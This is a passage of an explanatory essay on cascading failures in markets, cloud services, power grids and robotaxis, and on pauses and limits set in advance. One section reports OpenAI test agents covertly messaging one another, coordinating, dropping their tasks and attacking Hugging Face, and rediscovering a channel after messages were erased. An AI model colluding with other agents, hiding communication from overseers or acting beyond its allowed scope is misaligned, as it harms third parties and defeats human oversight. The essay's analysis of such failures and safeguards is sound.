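In the second week of August 2007, several of the world's most successful hedge funds lost money at a rate that was practically impossible according to their own models. In a paper written soon afterwards, Khandani and Lo reported that the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs had spoken of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Investigators of the flash crash could follow individual accounts, but nobody outside the firms concerned has had comparable records for the 2007 losses.

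These were quantitative funds, which use computer models to choose shares. Many were "market-neutral", meaning they bought shares that looked cheap and bet against shares that looked expensive, so that a general rise or fall in the market would affect them little. A Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value in a week. The largest fund at Tykhe Capital lost about 20% in the first days of August, and one at Renaissance Technologies, which had one of the best records in the industry, lost 8.7%.

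Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, explain the losses with the "unwind hypothesis" that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. In this account, the funds' sales lowered the prices of shares they owned, and their purchases to close bets against other shares raised the prices of those shares. Other funds with similar positions then lost money and had to sell too.

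Borrowing made this loop much stronger. Suppose a fund with $100 million of its own money owns $400 million of shares and has bet against another $400 million. If the shares it owns fall by 2% and the shares it bet against rise by 2%, the fund loses $16 million and has $84 million left. Its positions still add up to $800 million. To return to its original ratio of $8 of positions for every $1 of its own money, it must close $128 million of them, or 16%. It does this by selling shares that have fallen and buying back shares that have risen, which pushes those prices further in the directions they were already moving.

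The funds kept their holdings secret, but many had studied the same academic research on which kinds of shares do well. They herded because they were similar, and a feedback loop followed in which they affected one another only through share prices. Outsiders could not easily see this, because a fund that closes both sides of its bets sells some shares and buys others, which leaves the overall index little changed.

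Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' positions, so they built imaginary portfolios based on five well-known measures, such as a company's earnings relative to its share price, and calculated how these would have performed. The three portfolios that favoured cheap shares declined steadily through July, which suggests that somebody was already selling. They then used records of about 805 million trades in 1,500 companies' shares to simulate a simple market maker, which buys shares that have just fallen and sells shares that have just risen. This strategy normally made money, but it lost heavily in the week of 6 August. The results point to a brief burst of forced selling between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of Monday 6 August.

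According to Khandani and Lo, market makers began to withdraw on 8 August, which left the funds with fewer buyers when they most needed them. The simulated market maker did better the longer it could hold its shares, so anyone with the money and patience to wait could have profited. On Friday 10 August, the funds' strategies recovered much of what they had lost. Managers who had sold on Thursday to protect their investors had made their own losses permanent and added to those of other funds.

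The evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo warn readers to be as sceptical of their hypotheses as they are themselves. In their first paper, they assumed that some of the professionals involved knew what had happened. A year later, Khandani and Lo thought that even these people may not have been fully aware of their situation. Close monitoring by experts was little help because each manager could see his or her own losses, but not that dozens of similar funds were about to make the same trades.

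### Portfolio insurance in 1987

The same problem had occurred more publicly twenty years earlier. Portfolio insurance was a method of limiting losses by selling index futures as the market fell and buying them back as it rose. By 1987, American pension funds and other large investors were using it for $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. Any one investor could reasonably expect to find buyers for its futures, but all of them were following similar rules and would need buyers at the same time.

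Share prices fell by about 10% in the three days to Friday 16 October 1987. Nicholas Brady's presidential task force on the crash estimated that portfolio insurers' rules required them to sell at least $12 billion by then, but that they had sold less than $4 billion. On Monday they tried to make the remaining sales. Other investors who knew about these had reason to sell first, and the Dow fell 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage loss. Arbitrage spread the selling from futures to shares, as it did in 2010.

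Economists still disagree about how much of the 1987 crash portfolio insurance caused. Share prices also collapsed in countries where few investors used it, so it can't be the whole explanation. The case shows that openness alone does not prevent this kind of herding. The insurers of 1987 followed a widely advertised strategy and the hedge funds of 2007 kept theirs secret, but in both cases the firms tried to exit similar positions at once.

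### Selling engines on crypto exchanges

On crypto exchanges, the decision to sell is automated, whereas in 2007 hedge fund managers made it themselves. A trader might put up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin. If the price falls by nearly 10%, the trader's own money is almost gone, and the exchange's liquidation engine closes the position without the trader's approval. The sale lowers the price, which can trigger the liquidation of another trader's position.

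Exchanges affect one another because many value positions using an index of prices from several exchanges, and because arbitrageurs quickly close price gaps between them. Forced sales on one exchange can therefore trigger forced sales on another, which then lower the price on the first. If a liquidation engine can't find buyers at a price that covers a trader's debt, some exchanges close other customers' profitable positions to balance the books, which is called "auto-deleveraging". This protects the exchange but can cause more selling elsewhere. For example, a market maker who owns bitcoin on one exchange and has bet against it on another is safe whichever way the price moves. If the second exchange closes the bet, the market maker is exposed to a falling price and has to sell bitcoin too.

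All these mechanisms operated on 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced liquidations in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. It said the real total was probably higher, because Binance, the largest exchange, published at most one liquidation per second. These figures come from the industry's own data and are less reliable than the account-level records for 2010.

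Binance also had a problem with USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, which traders could use as security for their positions. Binance valued USDe at the price on its own exchange, which fell to about 65 cents while the token traded much closer to a dollar elsewhere. A trader's $1,000 of USDe suddenly counted as only $650 of security, and the engine could close the position even if the trader's bets had not lost any more money. Thousands of automatic decisions depended on this one local price, much as the ordering agent relied on one wrong count of heaters.

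Some traders blamed this fault for the whole crash, but the timeline Binance published contradicts them. According to the company, the general market reached its lowest point between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC, and USDe fell severely after 21:36. On that timeline, the fault could have worsened individual losses but couldn't have started the selling. This account favors Binance, although a false time for the market's low would be easy to detect from other exchanges' price records. Within days, Binance had paid about $283 million in compensation to customers who had used USDe and two similar tokens as collateral, and said it would change how it valued the tokens.

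## Accident reports from computing, power and transport

On 19 October 2025, a faulty record set off an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time in AWS's Northern Virginia data centres and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives a timeline. Engineers repaired the original fault in a little over two and a half hours, then spent the next twelve hours on failures that had started before that repair was finished or during the recovery.

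### An empty address record

Programs find each other on a network through DNS, a directory that turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS's database service, DynamoDB, has hundreds of thousands of entries in this directory, and automated systems keep them up to date. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans separately, so that if one fails, the others can carry on.

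That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but while it was working, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan to every address and began deleting old plans. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one, which the second Enactor's clean-up deleted. This left the entry for that address with no IP addresses, and the records in a state that prevented any Enactor from applying a later plan.

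Each Enactor followed its rules. AWS ran several copies for reliability, and the fault came from an interaction between two of them. Perrow saw this danger in adding safety devices. A second check just before writing would probably have stopped the Enactor from applying the old plan.

Every program that looked up the database in that region now failed to connect, including many of AWS's own services. Engineers identified the cause after 50 minutes, but had to restore some of their internal tools before they could go further. Customers also had trouble reporting problems. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. It did respond, but with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

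### An overload that outlasts its cause

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, depends on a manager program that checks every physical server every few minutes. These checks need the DynamoDB database. While it was unreachable, the checks failed, and more and more servers dropped off the list of those that could host new virtual machines. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the manager tried to restore all of these servers at once. The workload was so large that attempts timed out before they could finish and went back into the queue, so the manager made no progress even though the original fault was gone.

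Engineers call this a metastable failure, an overload that continues after its cause has gone. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) shows how one can arise on a single server. The server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. If a customer's program gets no answer within 5 seconds, it sends the request again, up to five times. Demand then jumps to 15 requests a second for ten minutes, and the queue fills to its limit of 150.

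A request at the back of that queue waits 15 seconds, by which time the customer's program has timed out and sent another. The server keeps processing abandoned requests while new copies arrive. If every attempt times out, each original request becomes six, so even normal demand of 5 a second becomes 30, three times what the server can handle. In the simulation, the server had still not recovered half an hour after demand returned to normal.

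When Isaacs and colleagues cut the queue limit to 35, the same server recovered. A full queue then took only 3.5 seconds to clear, so accepted requests usually got an answer before the customer's program timed out. The shorter queue rejected more requests during the surge, but it kept the server doing useful work.

The loop gain in this example depends on the state of the system. When the queue is short, few requests time out and a disturbance dies away, but when it is long, delays cause retries, which lengthen the delays. In the researchers' mathematical model, the tipping point was about 40 requests in the queue with at least 30 more waiting to be sent again. Testing the server with small surges would not reveal this tipping point, because the server would recover every time.

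The server stays overloaded after the surge ends. Because each request is attempted six times, the queue would begin to shrink only if new requests fell below about 1.7 a second, a third of their normal rate. Operators therefore have to turn away customers whom the server could easily have served an hour earlier.

### How common these failures are

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the failures studied, and in more than 55% engineers cut load directly, for example by slowing or dropping requests. The method partly explains the 55% figure, because the researchers treated cuts in load as one sign that a failure was metastable. Companies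 also tend to publish reports only on serious outages, so the study can't show how often systems recover from such overloads unaided.

Operators often accept the risk because it saves money. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, answers 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 a second with the same database. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. The cache may then be slow to refill, because its answers come from the overloaded database.

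In *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), Bronson and colleagues regard the loop that sustains such failures as the root cause, rather than the event that triggers them. They argue, in a passage quoted by Brooker (2021), that many triggers can lead to the same failure, so removing the loop is more likely to prevent the next outage. The AWS case supports this argument. Correcting the Enactors removes one way the database can become unreachable, but a mistaken configuration could also make it unreachable, and the manager program would again face a mass of expired checks. AWS promised to correct the Enactors, and also to test the manager's recovery and slow incoming work in a related system when its queue grows.

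### What the engineers did by hand

Engineers had no established procedure for recovering from the manager's collapse, and they tried several remedies before finding one that worked, nearly two hours after the database had come back. They then had to deal with a backlog in the system that connects new virtual machines to the network. Until a new machine was connected, it could fail an automatic health check even though nothing was wrong with it.

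The health checks caused another failure. A load balancer, which spreads traffic over many machines, removes any machine that fails a check and brings it back when it passes. Results kept switching between pass and fail, which overloaded the checking system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, which took whole groups of machines out of service. Some applications no longer had enough machines for their traffic, although healthy ones were available.

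These were the main manual steps:

| Pacific time, 20 October | What engineers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1:15 a.m. | Applied temporary fixes to the database's address | Some internal services and repair tools worked again |
| 2:25 a.m. | Finished restoring the DNS records | Customers could reconnect by 2:40 |
| 4:14 a.m. | Slowed incoming requests and restarted selected manager machines | All servers were back on the list by 5:28 |
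| 6:45 a.m. | Stopped a queue of machine replacements from growing | The queue began to clear that afternoon |
| After 7:04 a.m. | Held back less urgent jobs in a service that runs customers' code | Urgent jobs got priority, and the backlog cleared by 2:15 p.m. |
| 9:36 a.m. | Switched off automatic failover | Healthy machines returned to service |
| 11:23 a.m. | Began to relax the limits on requests | EC2 was back to normal by 1:50 p.m. |
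| 2:09 p.m. | Switched automatic failover back on | Normal protection resumed |

Most of these steps made the automation do less. Restarting the manager machines emptied their queues, and the limit on new requests stopped the queues from filling again. Switching off failover was riskier because it would have left any faulty machines in service. The engineers had to judge that most failed checks were false alarms. AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct them.

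### Rising voltage in Spain and Portugal

The operators of the Spanish grid had much less time than the engineers in Virginia, who had hours to experiment. On 28 April 2025, less than half a minute passed between the first large loss of generation and the separation of Spain and Portugal from the rest of the European grid. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, presents the findings of a 49-member panel led by experts from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators.

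The voltage on the grid was too high. Operators lower it by having power stations and other equipment absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth through the grid without delivering energy. Earlier that day, the Spanish and French operators had followed an agreed procedure to deal with oscillations on the grid. It worked, but it also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, although not beyond the permitted range.

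Spain's permitted voltage range was part of the problem. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before protective devices began to disconnect power stations. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they didn't absorb more when the voltage rose, and they absorbed less when they cut their output.

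At 12:32:57, the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation in Granada. It lost another 727 megawatts in Badajoz at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts across several provinces a second later. Each disconnected plant stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and caused more plants to disconnect. Small rooftop solar systems also switched off. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

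The three large losses total about 2,000 megawatts, or roughly 8% of Spain's demand, which the trade publication Digital Substation gives as 25,638 megawatts. The publication also reports that restoring power took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

A protective device is supposed to disconnect a plant when the voltage is high enough to damage its equipment. The blackout was only partly the combined result of devices doing this correctly. The panel found that many protection settings diverged from the applicable requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. Some conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than expected under the rules. The reasons for two of the early disconnections are unknown, according to Modern Power Systems.

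People did control some equipment that could have helped. Spanish operators manually connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some earlier because the oscillations had caused periods of low voltage. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there wasn't time to connect the rest. More staff would hardly have helped, because each switch took time and the cascade was over in seconds.

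Automatic systems in both countries started cutting off customers in time, but they were designed for a shortage of generation. When generation falls short, the grid's frequency drops, and cutting off some customers restores the balance. It also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The panel concluded that this defence couldn't stop the blackout because the cause was overvoltage, and called for better voltage control with existing technology.

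### The silent alarm in Ohio

The operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had time to act before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, but they didn't know they needed to. The alarm program in their control room stopped working at 2:14 p.m. without giving any sign that it had failed. The operators relied on it to tell them when something changed, and took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in order.

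Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the company's major transmission lines sagged into trees and disconnected, so other lines had to carry more power. Callers from neighbouring companies and elsewhere reported signs of trouble, but the operators saw nothing to confirm the reports. The company's computer staff restarted a server they knew had failed, but they didn't check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

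The organisation that coordinated the regional grid also lacked a full view of it. To correct a problem, an engineer there had switched off the automatic runs of a program that estimates the state of the grid, and then forgot to switch them back on. At about 4:05, another major line in Ohio disconnected, and the failure spread too quickly for anyone to stop it. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

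The joint American and Canadian task force that investigated the blackout concluded that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 could have prevented it. The operators had nearly two hours to do this after the alarm failed, but they lacked the information to justify such a drastic step. General Electric, which supplied the alarm program, later traced the fault to two processes changing the same data at the same time, much like the two Enactors at AWS. A regular test alarm would have revealed the failure even if nobody knew the cause, because the operators would have noticed when the test alarm didn't arrive.

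### Robotaxis waiting for permission

In San Francisco, a surge in requests for human help overloaded the remote workers who supervise Waymo's driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and switched off many traffic lights. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller.

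The cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., they began sending far more requests than usual and answers took longer, according to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's transport regulator. Some cars waited at dark intersections until someone replied. The company suspended its service about 55 minutes later.

Requests for help normally have unrelated causes, so a small staff can serve a large fleet. If 800 cars each need help 1% of the time, an average of eight need it at once, and 20 workers would almost always be enough. If a power cut means that a quarter of the cars need help at the same time, the same 20 workers have 200 requests to answer. At 30 seconds per answer, the last car waits five minutes. These figures are invented, because Waymo declined to tell city officials how many remote workers it has for each car.

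The cars could delay one another without exchanging messages because they all depended on the same remote workers. Stopped cars also blocked the road, sometimes for other robotaxis, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school. A worker who dealt with each car separately might tell one to go while another was still in its way. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which disrupted the link between the cars and the workers.

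Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. By the regulator's definition, they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they couldn't continue without outside help. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because it counted stops as cars. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, the company had to retrieve the car manually.

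Traffic jams and other drivers, rather than dark signals, caused some of these stops, and Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But even a low failure rate per crossing can hinder emergency services if the failures happen together on streets they need. SFCTA reports that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

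Waiting for human approval can cause problems when a car is in an intersection, even though requiring approval usually seems cautious. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and staff can mark an area as having a power cut. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, cars in a marked area don't need to ask for help at dark signals. Dropping this human check removes the bottleneck, but it also means relying more on the cars' own judgment at such intersections.

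### An attack by agents under test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and roughly 700 had joined the attack over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they shared discoveries, divided up work and adopted one another's goals, and how some stopped working on their own tasks. The first message dated from 12 May, during training, and an internal team noticed such activity later that month. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on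 call let the test continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the system that held the messages, which erased them. The people in charge didn't yet understand what the messages meant and resumed the tests, and by 8 July the agents had found a new way to communicate. Copying therefore can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents built on the same model and stuck on the same kind of task could rediscover it after the messages had gone. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after another security alert, and connected its agents to the attack the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled the stolen credentials by the time OpenAI contacted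 it about them.

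## Pauses and limits that people set in advance

Spain's grid operators had less than half a minute to stop the blackout of April 2025, and Knight Capital's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. Nobody can investigate a fault, choose a remedy and carry it out that quickly. People can still supervise such systems by setting limits in advance, when they have time to think, but they have to choose those limits without knowing what the next failure will look like.

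### Limits on markets, firms and software

A market-wide halt stops trading in every share at once. American exchanges normally stop for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. South Korea's thresholds are 8%, 15% and 20%, according to UA.News' *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%* (2026), and the fall must last a minute before the first halt begins.

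Price bands apply to one share at a time. Under the American system, called limit up-limit down, a large company's share can normally trade only within 5% of its average price over the previous five minutes, and most smaller companies' shares within 10%. If the average is $25 and the band is 5%, the share can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. When the lowest asking price drops to the bottom of the band, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders there. If they don't, every exchange pauses trading in the share for five minutes, and an auction then restarts it. The same rule applies when the highest bid rises to the top of the band.

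Pre-trade limits stop a single firm's orders before they reach an exchange. SEC Rule 15c3-5, under which the SEC penalised Knight, requires brokers to block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The European counterpart, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, also requires a kill switch that cancels all of a firm's waiting orders at once, though it can't reverse completed trades. Firms must also count how often a trading strategy repeats itself and disable it after a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Such a counter could have caught Knight's repeated orders.

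A limit that only warns people is much weaker than one that blocks an order. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the trader could dismiss a pop-up list of warnings without reading all of them. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and European share prices briefly dropped.

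Software engineers set similar limits. A retry limit caps how often programs repeat failed requests. On the overloaded server that Isaacs and colleagues simulated, capping retries at 10% of new requests would cut demand after the surge from as much as 30 requests a second to 5.5, well within the server's capacity, so the queue would clear. Engineers can also shed, or reject, requests that the server can't answer in time. A spending cap stops a program once it has used up its budget, but a program that spends $100 a minute will overshoot by $6,000 if billing records arrive an hour late.

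In a staged release, a new version goes to a few machines before the rest. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Windows customers without staging it. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million computers. A trial on 1% of them would probably have exposed the fault, because each computer crashed independently of the others. But a small trial can miss a fault that depends on how many copies are running. The heater firms' early orders, for example, sent prices out of control only when combined.

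### Do pauses calm prices?

Exchanges pause trading in a share only after a sharp move, and prices that have just moved sharply often move back, with or without a pause. The recovery after the five-second pause of 2010 therefore isn't enough to show whether pauses work. Researchers also need to estimate how prices would have moved without the pause.

American exchanges had no pauses for sharp moves in single shares until June 2010, when they began to pause a share for five minutes after a 10% move. They began replacing this rule with price bands in 2013. In the SEC paper *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, Hughes, Ritter and Zhang found that large, quick price reversals were rarer under the bands than before 2010. Whether the bands also did better than the first rule depended on the method. In another SEC paper, *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and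 Associated Events*, Moise and Flaherty (2017) found no overall drop in cancelled trades, their measure of erroneous ones, compared with the first rule. Pauses became rarer in large companies' shares but more frequent in smaller ones. Many other things changed between these periods, so the bands may not have caused any of these differences.

If a share doesn't trade in the opening auction, the exchange needs another starting price for its price band. Hughes reports in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan* that pauses fell by more than 75% after exchanges made a small technical change to how they chose that price. Many of the earlier pauses had probably come from a bad starting price rather than unusual trading.

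In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (2017), Hautsch and Horvath compared 1,513 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange with similar price moves in the same shares before June 2010. Pauses tended to break price trends, and the orders traders entered during a pause were informative about later prices. But volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices were higher than in the comparison cases. The extra volatility began before the pause and lasted up to half an hour after it.

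Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, reached a more favourable result for 500 large companies in Tokyo, where the exchange sets the limits in yen. Suppose the limit is ¥30 for shares priced between ¥1,000 and ¥1,500. A ¥1,000 share pauses after a 3% move, but a ¥1,490 share pauses after about 2%. If both fall by 2.5%, only the second pauses, for a reason that has little to do with news about either company. Kasahara and Yamada used such differences to estimate that pauses lowered volatility afterwards and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Traders used the time to enter orders against the price move.

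The two studies may both be right. All the Tokyo shares traded under the same rule, so comparing them shows what a pause does once it starts, but not how the rule changes trading beforehand. Most Tokyo pauses also happened at the morning opening, and they could end as soon as new orders brought the price back within the limit. Half lasted three minutes or less. The most important Tokyo result for supervisors worried about cascades is that the benefits were smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, particularly when the whole market was falling.

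The start of the pandemic in early 2020 severely tested American pauses. In *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, Moise (2023) found that prices reversed after 76% of pauses in larger companies' shares and funds and 79% in the rest. She inferred that most pauses followed a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers, not news about the company. Shares that paused cost more to trade than shares that reached the edge of their band without pausing, but this doesn't show that pauses raised the cost. A share pauses when nobody clears the waiting orders within 15 seconds, so it was probably harder to trade already. Moise also averaged costs over whole days, which mixes trading before and after the pause.

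The American market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020. According to DerivSource, the World Federation of Exchanges found that share prices stabilised and selling pressure eased afterwards. This is limited evidence, because the federation represents the exchanges that run these halts and all four halts happened within two weeks.

### A thousand pauses in one morning

Pausing trading in one share can disturb the price of another that depends on it. Many funds trade on exchanges, as shares do, and arbitrageurs keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If the price falls too far below that value, they buy the fund and sell the shares it holds. They can't do this safely while trading in the fund or some of those shares is paused.

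On Monday 24 August 2015, after a fall in Chinese shares, the SPY fund dropped more than 5% before the American market opened. E-mini futures fell to their own 5% limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading pauses that morning, all in funds. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that an SEC commissioner cited an estimate of more than 1,000 pauses in funds, or about 85% of the total. The two figures are consistent if 1,278 is the total for funds and companies together.

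Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. A pause could prolong such a gap, because the price at which a fund reopened became the centre of its new band. If a fund that held $100 of shares reopened at $70 because few buyers were ready, a 10% band would stop it from immediately trading above $77. A quick return to $100 could then set off another pause for rising too fast. The pauses didn't start the fall, but according to The Trade, the SEC's study found that trading rules and opening procedures had made the disruption worse.

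### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market until the next day. The index crossed both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January. That morning, the fall reached 7% about two minutes after the first halt ended, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

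Many economists suspect that the breaker sped up the selling it was meant to stop. In a feedback loop called the magnet effect, traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it begins, and their sales bring it closer. Suppose an investor who needs cash today expects a 1% better price if she waits an hour, but will lose 5% if a halt comes first and she can't sell. Waiting is worthwhile only while the chance of a halt is below one in six. Above that she sells, which lowers the price and raises the chance of a halt for everyone else.

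China's thresholds were unusually likely to produce this loop because, after the first halt, traders knew that a further drop of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. But there were only two such days, and investors were eager to sell on both, so it is hard to say how far prices would have fallen without the breaker.

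Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model in which volatility rises steeply as the market nears the threshold, and they report data that support it. Hautsch and Horvath also found higher volatility before Nasdaq pauses, which is consistent with the model. However, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading tended to calm down as shares approached their daily limits, and Hautsch and Horvath saw some traders step in against a price trend before a pause, apparently because the rule protected them if the trend continued.

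The magnet effect is hard to measure because prices near a threshold got there by falling quickly, and a fast fall looks much like a pull towards the threshold. Sifat and Mohamad (2020) describe the results as mixed in their review, *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*. Most studies concern single shares or futures because market-wide halts are rare. Rules also differ between exchanges, and a trader has much more reason to hurry if the halt will last until tomorrow than if it will last five minutes.

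Designers may be able to weaken this side effect by changing what triggers the halt. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the effect was weaker when high volatility triggered the halt than when a fixed price did.

### South Korea in 2026

Market-wide trading halts were no longer rare in South Korea in 2026. On 23 June, the KOSPI share index fell by 10% and trading stopped for 20 minutes. Goldman and Towfighi, in *Wall Street is getting trampled by an AI sell-off*, saw no obvious trigger. On 6 November, trading stopped at 9:03 a.m., after a sell-off in American technology shares. This was the year's tenth halt according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), though some outlets counted eleven. The index fell by as much as 8.7% and closed down 6%, as International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*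 reports.

Neither the partial recovery in November nor the deeper fall in June shows whether the halts worked. In November, the government held an emergency meeting the same day, and a halt always starts at an unusually low price, from which some recovery is likely anyway. In June, prices might have dropped further without the halt. Researchers could compare days when the index fell just over 8% with days when it stopped just short, although a magnet effect would spoil the comparison by pushing the index past 8% on some days when it would otherwise have stopped short.

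These halts also stopped trading in shares that had little to do with the fall. Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory chips, make up about half of the index. Both fell by more than 12% on 23 June, which accounted for over 6 percentage points of the index's 10% fall. Korea has a narrower tool, called a sidecar, that suspends automated trading linked to index futures and lets ordinary share trading continue.

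### False alarms and missed cascades

A threshold that stops more cascades usually also stops more harmless price moves. Suppose a market has 1,000 sharp falls a year, and 10 of them would turn into cascades. A tight threshold halts 9 of the 10 cascades, but also 20% of the harmless falls. A loose one halts 6 cascades and 2% of the harmless falls. If a false alarm costs $1 million and a missed cascade $50 million, the results are:

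| Rule | Missed cascades | False alarms | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight threshold | 1 | 198 | $248 million |
| Loose threshold | 4 | 20 | $220 million |
| Tight threshold after a short wait | 1 | 22 | $72 million |

If neither threshold has a wait, the loose one costs slightly less than the tight one. But if a missed cascade cost $100 million, the tight threshold would cost $298 million and the loose one $420 million. People who set a limit are therefore also estimating how much a missed cascade would cost, even if they have never seen one.

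The last row shows why the American bands include a 15-second wait. In 2025, shares reached the edge of their band 97,195 times, but exchanges paused trading 10,763 times, or about 11% as often, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The table assumes that a wait reduces false alarms in the same proportion and that every cascade outlasts it. A wait is acceptable only if the cascade is slow enough. In 15 seconds, Knight's positions grew by about $37 million. In Spain, 15 seconds was more than half the time between the grid's first large loss of generation and its separation from the rest of Europe.

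The threshold that works best for one firm may work badly if every firm uses it, as Kohli's test of varied risk rules suggests.

### How long to stop, and who restarts

A pause should last long enough for buyers to arrive, but a longer one gives traders more reason to sell before it begins. Its effect also depends on whether traders can enter new orders during it. In Tokyo and on Nasdaq they can, and these orders help to find a price. During a Korean halt, UA.News reports, traders can cancel orders but not enter new ones, so no new buyers can join until the auction that follows.

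Markets usually restart after a fixed time, with an auction to find a price. This suits a shortage of buyers, who may return in that time, but not a software fault like Knight's, because the program would resume sending the same orders. The European rule on repeated trades therefore leaves the restart to a member of staff, who can first check that the cause has gone.

If linked markets don't stop together, trading can move to one that is still open. When trading in a share is paused in the United States, the pause applies on every exchange there. But American funds that hold Korean shares can keep trading while Seoul is halted, and the funds' prices may drift away from the value of those shares. Limits may also not cover all trading hours. American exchanges planned to start overnight share trading in December 2026, and the committee that runs the price bands was preparing to extend them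 to those hours.

### Limits for AI agents

A market circuit breaker can track price, which combines the effects of everyone's trades in one number. AI agents produce no such number. An operator can count their messages, spending, deleted files or newly started agents, but these counts measure activity, not harm. A limit of 100 deletions an hour would stop an agent that is clearing out 10,000 temporary files but not one that deletes the only copy of a customer database.

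Limits based on simple counts work best against repetition, such as the nine-day message loop in the *Agents of Chaos* test. They would not have caught the outdated notice that Xie and colleagues planted, because catching a false claim requires judging its content. The filters that Xie and colleagues built judge content, but a program that does this can be fooled.

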